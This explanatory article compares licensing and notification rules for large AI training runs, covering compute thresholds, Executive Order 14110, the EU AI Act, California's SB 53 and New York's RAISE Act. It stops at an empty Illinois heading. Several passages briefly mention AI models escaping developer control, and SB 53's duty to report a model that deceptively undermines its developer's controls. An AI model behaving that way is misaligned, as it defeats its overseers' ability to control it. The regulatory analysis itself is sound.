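# Licensing versus notification regimes for large AI training runs

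## Large training runs and four ways to oversee them

A training run is the process of producing an artificial intelligence (AI) model by running computations on data. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and only a few companies can afford one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that these companies attempt such a run once or twice a year, and expected the cost to rise to billions and then tens of billions of dollars if the trend held. Governments take an interest because the resulting models may help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or may escape their developer's control. Another reason is that much of what a model can do is discovered only after training.

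The dispute over licensing and notification is about what the law should require of a company before it starts a large training run. Licensing requires a regulator to approve the run, while notification requires the company only to report it before going ahead. Some proposals combine notification with a waiting period or a legal power to stop the run. Others create no legal duty and rely on companies' promises.

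### The life of a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure called its architecture. Training changes the numbers until the model performs well on the data.

In the planning stage, the developer chooses the architecture, the number of parameters and settings such as how fast the parameters may change. It also collects and cleans the training data, tests ideas in small runs and reserves the chips. Belfield points out that companies already assess risks at this stage for their own purposes.

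The next stage is pre-training, which can take several months. The model processes a large and varied body of data, which for a language model is text cut into short fragments (tokens), and the software adjusts the model's parameters whenever it predicts the next token badly. Developers save copies of the unfinished model along the way. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Frontier AI Regulation* that regulators might require tests on these copies to detect dangerous abilities before the run ends.

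In post-training, the developer makes the pre-trained model usable by training it further on examples of particular tasks (fine-tuning), rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and adding the ability to operate software tools. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the computation for fine-tuning at about 1 percent of that for pre-training in the usual case, and at 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. Since 2024, developers have put much more computation into training by reward, so post-training now makes up a larger share of the total.

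Companies usually use a model internally before releasing it, and sometimes they never release it. Staff work with the model and paid testers try it out. Anderljung and colleagues add that a company may never intend to release a model widely, and may use it to develop intellectual property that it sells in other forms. The model is also worth stealing by this point. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, notes that the weights amount to a single computer file, so a thief who copies the file gets the trained model without paying for the training.

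A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API), in which case it can later withdraw access. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall the copies.

In practice the stages overlap, because a company can use one version internally while it trains the next, and can retrain a model after release. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, treat a model's life as beginning at "the start of the large pre-training run" and including all later development by the same provider. A rule that applied only at release would take effect after the company had used the model and after outsiders could have stolen it.

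### Measuring the size of a run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can perform per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

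For a language model, engineers commonly estimate the total from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The factor 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Producing a prediction takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change each parameter takes about twice as many, or 4. The formula ignores some smaller computations, and for a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, N counts only those in use.

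Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This run is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in US state laws. With the same number of parameters, it would exceed the US threshold if trained on more than about 42 trillion tokens. The run would take nine and a half weeks on 20,000 A100 chips at their rated speed. A real run would take longer, since chips seldom reach that speed in training. Belfield gives about 2 × 10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10^25 for its GPT-4, and considers a run of 2 × 10^29 possible by 2030.

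EU law accepts both methods of calculation. A provider may track its chip use or estimate the number of operations from the model's architecture, according to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP.

The developer sets N and D during planning, so it can estimate C before the run begins. Heim and Koessler count this among the main reasons for tying legal duties to compute. Capabilities can be tested only once the model exists. They also make clear that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and they would use a threshold only as a first filter, to pick out the models that call for notification and closer study. A threshold determines which runs the law covers but not what the developer must do, so a legislature could attach either a notice rule or a licence requirement to the same 10^26 FLOP.

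### What happens if the regulator says nothing

The four approaches are easiest to tell apart by what a developer may do if the regulator doesn't reply. Suppose that on 1 March a developer sends a regulator its plan for a large training run and never gets a reply. Under a plain notice rule, it may start anyway. Under a rule with a 30-day waiting period, it may start on 31 March. Under a licensing rule, it may not start at all. If the only constraint is a voluntary commitment, the law never required the developer to send the plan.

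| Approach | Legal duty before the run | If the regulator is silent | Who must act to prevent the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice rule | Inform the state | The run goes ahead | The regulator, if some other law gives it the power |
| Waiting period | Inform the state, then wait | The run goes ahead after a fixed time | The regulator, before the time is up |
| Licence | Obtain approval | The run remains unlawful | Nobody |
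| Voluntary commitment | None | The run goes ahead | The company itself |

The last column matters most when the regulator is short of staff or slow. A backlog delays both safe and dangerous runs under a licence, but both can go ahead under a notice rule or a waiting period.

A notice rule gives officials information but no authority to act on it. To respond to an alarming notice, they also need a stop power, meaning legal authority to delay, restrict or halt a run or model that needed no approval to begin. A waiting period includes a limited stop power, since the regulator can object before the period ends. A broader one could also apply later, to a run in progress or a model already in use. In either case the state must step in to stop the company, whereas under a licence the company must get approval before it proceeds.

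The approaches can also follow one another. Belfield sketches a path in which developers first notify the regulator of planned runs. As models become more capable, they would next have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Later, the regulator might have to approve particular runs in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. On this view a notice rule is a first step towards a licence, so anyone who supports notice because it leaves companies free to proceed has reason to look closely at the later steps.

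### A licence for a company, a run or a release

People who argue about "licensing AI" often mean different things by it. A licence can apply to a company, as with a bank, which needs authorisation to operate and can lose it. It can also apply to a single training run, or to the release of a finished model, much as a drug maker needs approval before selling a new medicine. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to develop from a licence to deploy, and note that in both cases the state could license the activity or the entity that carries it out.

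In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a US AI law (Office of Senator Blumenthal). Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body, and their licences would require them to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Most of these conditions concern how a company is managed, and a company that met them could presumably train one model after another. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* describes the senators' later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their systems for testing after training but before deployment. Under Belfield's proposal, particular runs would need advance approval, which is a run licence in the strict sense. He treats authorisation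 of release as a separate step.

A state can require approval at more than one stage. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss approval before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the weights and before it gives customers access through an API. They point to nuclear power in the United States, where a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it.

Some of the best-known statements in favour of licensing do not separate the stages at which a licence could be required. Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, told the US Senate in 2023 that "we need a licensing regime". The passage, which Anderljung and colleagues reproduce, covers the models that companies are building, the compute they use, the publication of trained models, and security guarantees before deployment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also supported licensing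 before the Senate that year, but in the testimony Salvador quotes, he tied it to risk assessments before deployment. Neither statement by itself shows support for requiring permission before a training run begins.

An objection to one kind of licence may likewise carry little weight against another. The objection that nobody can examine a model before it exists applies to a run licence but hardly at all to a release licence. The risk of theft before release is a reason to doubt that a release licence is enough, but it is a weak objection to a run licence with strict security conditions.

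Another proposal sounds like company licensing but need not involve a licence. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large AI developers as businesses, because the features that identify a dangerous model change too quickly for a statute to track. Their argument concerns whom the law covers, so a legislature that accepted it could still choose whether to require notice or approval.

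### From the first calls for licensing to the end of 2026

The Senate testimony and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework date from 2023, but the US government's first compute threshold only required reporting. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about current or planned training above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, which requires providers to notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill with a compute threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The state's later transparency law took effect in January 2026. *United States*, Tam's survey of the new rules, also lists New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois requirement for yearly independent audits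 from 2028.

Demands for binding federal rules returned in 2026. The Trump administration mostly favoured voluntary arrangements, although National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* noted reports in May that it was considering requiring government clearance before certain models could be released. In July the FRONTIER Act was introduced in the House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two original sponsors, was revising it to expand incident reporting and add audits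 where AI systems help to build new ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated its own draft bill. It would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to block the release or use of a model that posed a near-term catastrophic risk, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

As these accounts describe them, neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft would require developers to get approval before a training run. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. With different parties controlling Congress and the White House, the law firm considers the scope and timing of any such law uncertain.

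## The case for requiring notice instead of a licence

People who prefer notice to a licence argue that governments know too little about large training runs to decide which ones to forbid, and that a duty to report would provide that information without burdening developers much. They do not usually claim that the runs are safe, and many accept that licences may be needed later.

### The registry proposal and related views

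Four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments keep a register of the most capable generative models. Hadfield, a scholar of law and technology, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Cuéllar was a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company.

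Under their scheme, developers of models slightly above GPT-4's level would file a confidential description with a secure government office, perhaps in the Department of Commerce. The description would cover the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but the model and the data files would stay with the company. Nobody could lawfully deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would ask their suppliers for proof of registration. A developer that filed a deceptive or inadequate description would at least lose its registration. The proposal adds no other duties for now. They contrast this with the draft EU law of that year, which would have put the details in a public database and attached further requirements.

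The ban on unregistered models makes this scheme stricter than a plain notice rule. A developer can still register a model by filing an honest description, without anyone judging whether the model is safe. But removing a model from the register would make it unlawful to use, which gives the office something close to a power to ban individual models.

The ban applies to deployment and use, so the government might hear of a model only after training. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the idea that Hadfield co-wrote, expressly sets the deadline before public deployment. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) advised the White House that developers should report training runs above a threshold. The four were researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, writing in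 their own names. As a first step, they suggested a voluntary pilot in which companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would share their compute use and capability test results before and during training.

They thought reporting alone was not enough and also asked for compulsory risk assessments, outside scrutiny and cybersecurity standards. They thought deployment, and possibly development, might need a licence in future, but were unsure whether the next generation of models would warrant one.

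Heim and Koessler would use training compute only as a first filter for notice and closer study. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Because each of these relationships is imprecise, they argue that compute should trigger only light, reversible duties, and that the results of the study should determine any restrictions. A licence could still fit this approach if the law used compute to decide who must apply and then judged each application on better evidence. But applying itself takes time and money, and Heim and Koessler hold that stricter requirements call for a higher compute threshold.

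### Six premises

These views support an argument with six premises, although none of the writers relies on all of them:

1. Only developers know what they are training.
2. Regulators have no settled standards for granting or refusing a licence.
3. Notice costs little, and only a few companies have to give it.
4. Wrongful refusals and delays are costly.
5. A register and its trained staff can support a licence later.
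6. A licence favours established companies more than notice does.

The conclusion is that the law should require notice now and leave licences until the state knows enough to run them well.

Evidence from 2024 supports the claim that only developers know what they are training. By July, Heim and Koessler counted one model on the EU market, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 FLOP. Outside analysts estimated that GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few others had also exceeded that threshold. Outsiders could estimate the compute used for a finished model, but they had no comparable way to learn what a company planned to train next. This is a good reason for a government to demand information, but not to prefer notice to a licence, because a licence application would contain the same information and more.

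The lack of standards counts against licences in particular. McKernon and colleagues (2024) consider licensing effective in mature industries, where regulators understand what reduces the risk, but judged that safety tests for AI models and security practices at AI companies had not reached that stage. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) compare testing models with crash-testing cars. A crash test works because it imitates accidents that cars really have, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use when its developer trains it, so an examiner does not know what to imitate. Researchers also lack an agreed measure of catastrophic risk. And since developers update their models often, a licensing agency would have to decide how large a change requires a new application.

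The problem has persisted since the models of 2024. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) still doubts that formal safety tests could work as a condition of release, because the risks are so broad and the technology changes so fast. These objections are strongest against a licence that depends on whether a future model will be safe. A licence could instead depend on whether the company protects its weights from theft, and general standards for information security already exist. Schuett and colleagues cite ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, but add that AI developers would need adapted versions.

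Notice costs the developer little if the form is short. McKernon and colleagues would ask mainly for facts the company already has, including the parameter count, compute, origin of the data, security measures and any test results. Companies could file related models as one family and would check each entry twice a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $70 million, excluding staff and preliminary experiments. A hypothetical $500,000 filing would add less than 1 percent to that bill.

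The state also bears costs, because someone must check the filings. Guha and colleagues point out that regulators could verify some claims only through an in-depth audit, for which they may lack the authority and staff. Their example is the US register of clinical trials. Federal law requires sponsors to report their results to it, and late reports can bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day. Yet a study they cite found violations in almost 55 percent of sampled trials, and officials had avoided punishing the offenders. A register of AI models would also collect trade secrets and hazardous technical details in one place, where they could be stolen. A notice rule run very cheaply may therefore produce unreliable information, and paying for audits and security would bring its cost closer to that of a licence.

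How much delay a licence would cause depends on the agency that issues it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 2.8 years to review new medicines between 1986 and 1992, according to Guha and colleagues. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, but researchers suspected that the agency had saved some of that time by relying on less evidence. If a company attempts a frontier run once or twice a year, as Belfield wrote, a ten-month review could take up most of the time between models. An agency that examined only a security plan might need a few weeks.

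A refusal can also be mistaken. Koonin lists drug discovery, medical diagnosis and weather forecasting among the fields that better models are improving, and a wrongful refusal would sacrifice some of those gains. But wrongful approvals also do harm, and a notice rule lets through every run that a licensing agency would have been right to refuse. The premise about harmful mistakes therefore supports neither regime until someone compares the two kinds of mistake.

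Advocates of notice hope that a register could later support a licence, and US medical-device law offers a working model. Manufacturers must register with the FDA and list their devices before selling them, but only some of the riskier devices need approval in advance. Guha and colleagues add that a register gives each system a fixed identity, which officials need to match accident reports to the right model. Hadfield and colleagues expect the registration office to become a centre of public expertise, but that depends on what the forms contain. Officials will learn little about judging models from a list of names and sizes, and more from test results and safety plans. A government short of technical staff could also design the register badly, a danger noted in *Position* (2024), a paper on the tools and talent that AI governance requires.

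The register must also last long enough to be useful. The federal reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months, too short for any licence to build on it. A statutory duty would be harder to remove.

The last premise is that licensing could weaken competition, because a new company has less revenue to pay for an application and may run out of money while it waits for an answer. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024), a researcher's blog post, calls prior approval "massively onerous" and favours rules that give new entrants an advantage. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the article by Guha and colleagues, also warns that licensing could consolidate the market in a few rich companies, but finds that many of the same concerns apply to registration. If the compute threshold is high, a simple form should have little effect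 on competition, because any company that can spend $70 million on computation for one run can afford to complete it. The main remaining burden is the wait for approval, which a plain notice rule does not impose.

### When a licence is worth its extra cost

A short calculation shows how these premises fit together. Let p be the chance that a run is dangerous, meaning that it will cause a harm H unless someone prevents it. Let d be the chance that a licensing system prevents the harm, and r the chance that a notice rule does. The expected harm per run is then p × H × (1 − d) under a licence and p × H × (1 − r) under notice. Subtracting one from the other gives the benefit of the licence, so a licence beats notice when:

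p × H × (d − r) > extra cost of the licence per run

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the harm is $1 trillion, and a licence would prevent it 30 percent of the time (d = 0.3) and notice 10 percent of the time (r = 0.1). Suppose also that a licence costs $500 million more per run than notice. That sum might consist of a 90-day delay at $4 million a day ($360 million), a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing a run worth $2 billion ($100 million), and $40 million for preparing and reviewing the application.

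If one run in a thousand is dangerous (p = 0.001), the licence prevents an additional 0.001 × $1 trillion × 0.2 = $200 million of expected harm. This is less than $500 million, so notice is the better rule. If one run in a hundred is dangerous (p = 0.01), the figure is $2 billion and the licence is better. The two rules break even at p = 0.0025, or one run in 400.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point:

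| Assumption | d − r | Extra cost per run | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.2 | $500 million | 1 in 400 |
| Notice prevents nothing (r = 0) | 0.3 | $500 million | 1 in 600 |
| A licence prevents only 15 percent (d = 0.15) | 0.05 | $500 million | 1 in 100 |
| The review takes 300 days | 0.2 | $1.34 billion | about 1 in 150 |
| The harm is $10 trillion | 0.2 | $500 million | 1 in 4,000 |

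The case for notice is strongest when dangerous runs are rare, or when examiners cannot recognise them in advance, which would keep d close to r. If d is no higher than r, a licence that costs more than notice is never worth the extra cost, however great the harm. Nobody has measured p, and d depends on whether anyone can judge how dangerous a run is before it begins.

The formula also explains the advice to require reports now and perhaps licences later. If more capable models are more likely to be dangerous, p rises over time and eventually passes the break-even value. A legislature could apply the same logic to size, requiring notice above one compute threshold and a licence above a much higher one. In either case, someone has to recognise when p has risen far enough, and the register is supposed to provide the evidence.

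The calculation treats a trillion-dollar disaster as equivalent to a thousand billion-dollar losses, although many people would pay more than the expected value to avoid an irreversible catastrophe. It also leaves out rival developers abroad, who might gain ground during a delay at home.

### Notice without authority

One objection is that without the power to stop a training run, a notice requirement only lets the government learn of a danger sooner. The clinical-trial register strengthens this objection, because officials hardly used the penalties that the law provided.

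Hadfield and colleagues answer that governments already have much of the necessary authority. Governments restrict the export of sensitive technology and the development of biological weapons, and a register would help officials enforce those laws by showing who is responsible for which model. A company that evaded such a simple duty would also attract attention from law enforcement. This reply covers only conduct that is already illegal, so it does not address a company that lawfully trains a model it may lose control of.

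Reporting can also change what companies do. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. Executive Order 14110 required developers to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, but did not require them to do any red-teaming. Heim and Koessler thought the reporting duty would still push companies to test, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

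*Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, an essay on corporate disclosure, describes another route. US securities law requires listed companies to publish their material risks, and auditors, banks and others then act on the information. This mechanism depends on publication, but under the confidential register that Hadfield and colleagues propose, auditors and banks would learn nothing from the filings unless officials chose to release some.

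Guha and colleagues conclude that registration is most clearly useful when it informs a decision the government has to make. Koonin opposes approval before release but comes close to agreeing. He proposes that companies keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, which a designated government body could inspect in confidence. He also sees merit in letting supervisors require a company to reduce a risk before it becomes a crisis. The federal government has been more cautious. According to Koonin, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators and barred interpreting it as authority for compulsory licensing or clearance.

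The objection therefore holds against a notice rule that gives nobody the power to intervene, and the usual remedy is to add that power. It is a weaker argument for a licence. With the invented numbers above, even if notice prevented nothing, the break-even point would fall only from one dangerous run in 400 to one in 600.

### Regulating uses instead of training

A more radical objection is that the law should require neither notice nor a licence, because training a model harms nobody. On this view, the law should instead deal with what people do with models, such as lending money, selecting job applicants, diagnosing patients or attacking computer networks. Legislators understand these activities, and agencies already supervise many of them.

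Koonin supplies much of the reasoning, although he does not go that far himself, since he would require developers to keep records. He thinks governments can regulate the use of AI within their own countries, and already do, but that no single country can control the development of more capable models. Researchers publish their methods, anyone can rent chips, and a training run looks like any other large computation from outside. A company that found domestic rules intolerable could move abroad or publish its weights. States also have strong military and economic reasons to break any agreement that holds them back.

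Guha and colleagues raise a related doubt about biological weapons. They found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers on making a pandemic pathogen as students had obtained from chatbots in 2023. They suggest that if the knowledge is available anyway, the state might do better to control laboratories and materials. Their comparison concerned early chatbots, so it is weak evidence about later models. Koonin sees a weakness in relying on controls over materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but AI tools may help someone design a new sequence that is not on the lists.

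The objection is right for many harms, and supporters of compute thresholds accept this. Heim and Koessler write that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. For instance, rules on hiring should cover a biased hiring system, whatever the size of its model.

Rules on use work less well when the user ignores the law or when the harm comes before any sale. A criminal who has downloaded a model's weights will not comply with a rule on acceptable uses, and rules on products and services would not cover a developer's internal use of a model. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, concluded that governments should set thresholds for frontier models and keep track of the data centres able to produce them, because it is so hard to stop a dangerous model from spreading once it exists (CNAS, 2023).

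Concern about losing ground to other countries is also a much weaker argument against a notice rule without a waiting period than against licensing. A licence requirement can delay a domestic developer while its foreign rivals continue, whereas such a notice rule leaves the developer's timetable almost unchanged.

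## What existing notice and reporting rules require

The closest thing to a plain notice rule for training runs was a US federal scheme that the government dropped before completing it. Of the laws now enacted in Europe and the United States, only the EU's AI Act can require a developer to report a run before it starts. California, New York and Illinois use a compute threshold to decide which companies their laws cover, but the main reporting duties begin later, when a company releases a model, uses it internally or has an accident with it.

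### The federal scheme of 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110 directed the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies that intended to develop powerful general-purpose models or acquire very large computing clusters. The department was to do this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president authority over industry for national defence. In January 2024 the White House announced that companies already had to report. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) links that announcement to a first compulsory survey. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

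The proposed rule had two triggers. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, on any kind of AI model. The other was buying or building a computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second and connections between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second. About 320,000 A100 chips would reach 10^20 operations per second, and at full speed they would finish a 10^26 run in less than twelve days. A much smaller cluster could do the same run over several months, so the department needed both triggers to identify everyone who was training at this scale or could soon do so. It estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, according to Mayer Brown.

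Companies would have filed on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, and each filing would have covered everything planned for the next six months. A company that planned well ahead would therefore have given between three and six months' notice of a run. One that decided on 20 July to start training on 1 September would have missed the July filing, and its next would have been due on 15 October, six weeks after the run began.

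The first filing only had to identify the planned activity. The department would then ask about the training and its security, who held the model's weights and how the company protected them, and the results of red-teaming. Suppose a company reported in April a run planned for September, and officials sent their questions on 1 May. The company would have had 30 days, until 31 May, to answer. If the answers were incomplete, officials could demand a corrected version within 14 days, and repeat the demand until satisfied. The company would have had seven days to answer any clarifying questions. The rule set no deadline for officials to send their first questions, but if they sent them promptly, the department could have known a good deal about this run before it started.

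A company that reported a run or a cluster had to file in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report. Officials would therefore have noticed if a known developer stopped reporting.

The filings would have gone by email to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls. The proposed text had no confidentiality clause of its own, but the Defense Production Act restricts the publication of confidential information that the government collects under it. According to Mayer Brown, the penalty for failing to report was a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of a run that takes tens of millions of dollars, though the threat of prison might have concerned the executives responsible. The rule would not have let the bureau delay or stop a run.

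President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the department never made the proposed rule final. No company ever had to make a quarterly filing under it, so there is no evidence of how well its detailed design would have worked. The proposal also cited the Defense Production Act, which remained in force after the order was revoked, so a later president could presumably try the same approach without new legislation.

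### The European Union's duty to notify

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to meet this test once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a threshold ten times lower than the American one. The European Commission can also classify a model this way on its own initiative. The threshold applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

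Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The duty can therefore apply to planned models as well as finished ones. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission says it expects developers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could read Article 52 differently.

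Suppose that on 1 March a developer decides on a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It then knows it will pass the threshold, so its notice is due by 15 March. If it starts training on 10 March and notifies the Commission on 14 March, it has complied with Article 52. The EU rule has no waiting period, so the Commission may hear of a run several months before it starts or several days after.

The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. A provider may argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category, and the provider must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 78 requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but the Commission must publish a list of the models in the category.

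The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California

California enacted SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, eight months after the federal scheme ended. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened an expert group to develop a framework for frontier models after vetoing SB 1047, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law has applied since 1 January 2026.

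California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or other substantial changes by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one, so a newcomer that intends to pass the threshold comes under the law on the first day of its run. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

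The law requires four kinds of document:

- A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must review the framework every year, and explain any material change within 30 days.
- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, giving such facts as the intended uses and the languages supported. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and of the part that outside evaluators played in them.
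- A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its own choosing.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

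A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same is true of a loss of control over the model. A developer that discovers such a theft therefore does not have to report it on that ground until somebody is hurt. The main exception is deception by the model, which the developer must report even if nobody has been harmed, provided that the model was undermining the developer's controls outside a test and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

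Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the California Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. These reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details in the documents they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years.

The Office must review the incident reports, and the state may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The Act itself gives the Office no power to question a company, inspect it or block a model's release. Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which may not exceed $1 million per violation. Only large developers face this penalty, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under the Act if it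 doesn't.

A large developer can also incur the penalty by breaking its own framework, which gives some legal force to promises that were previously voluntary. But someone has to discover the breach first. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act's text supports this criticism, which makes its protection of whistleblowers important. Employees who work on safety risks may tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger, and the company may not punish them for it.

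### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law much closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same thresholds (10^26 operations and $500 million), framework and report on release as SB 53. The law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's universities.

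Developers have less time to report an incident, 72 hours from when they establish that one has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months unless the state agrees to a different schedule, whereas in California the company can choose a different schedule itself. The reports and summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Both are exempt from public disclosure, as in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

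New York also added a duty that SB 53 lacks. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three people officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed.

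The state opened a portal for these registrations in November 2026, and large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until 1 January 2027 to register. The trade publication The Paypers reported that the new office, DIGIT, will work with a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the companies' safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. This is more technical help than the statute provides for, but companies do not have to submit a model to the centre before training or releasing it.

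A company that fails to register can incur a penalty of $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 over a year, or about half a percent of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated the computation in a 10^26 run would cost. A spokesperson declined to tell journalists how the state would enforce the registration requirement.

### Illinois

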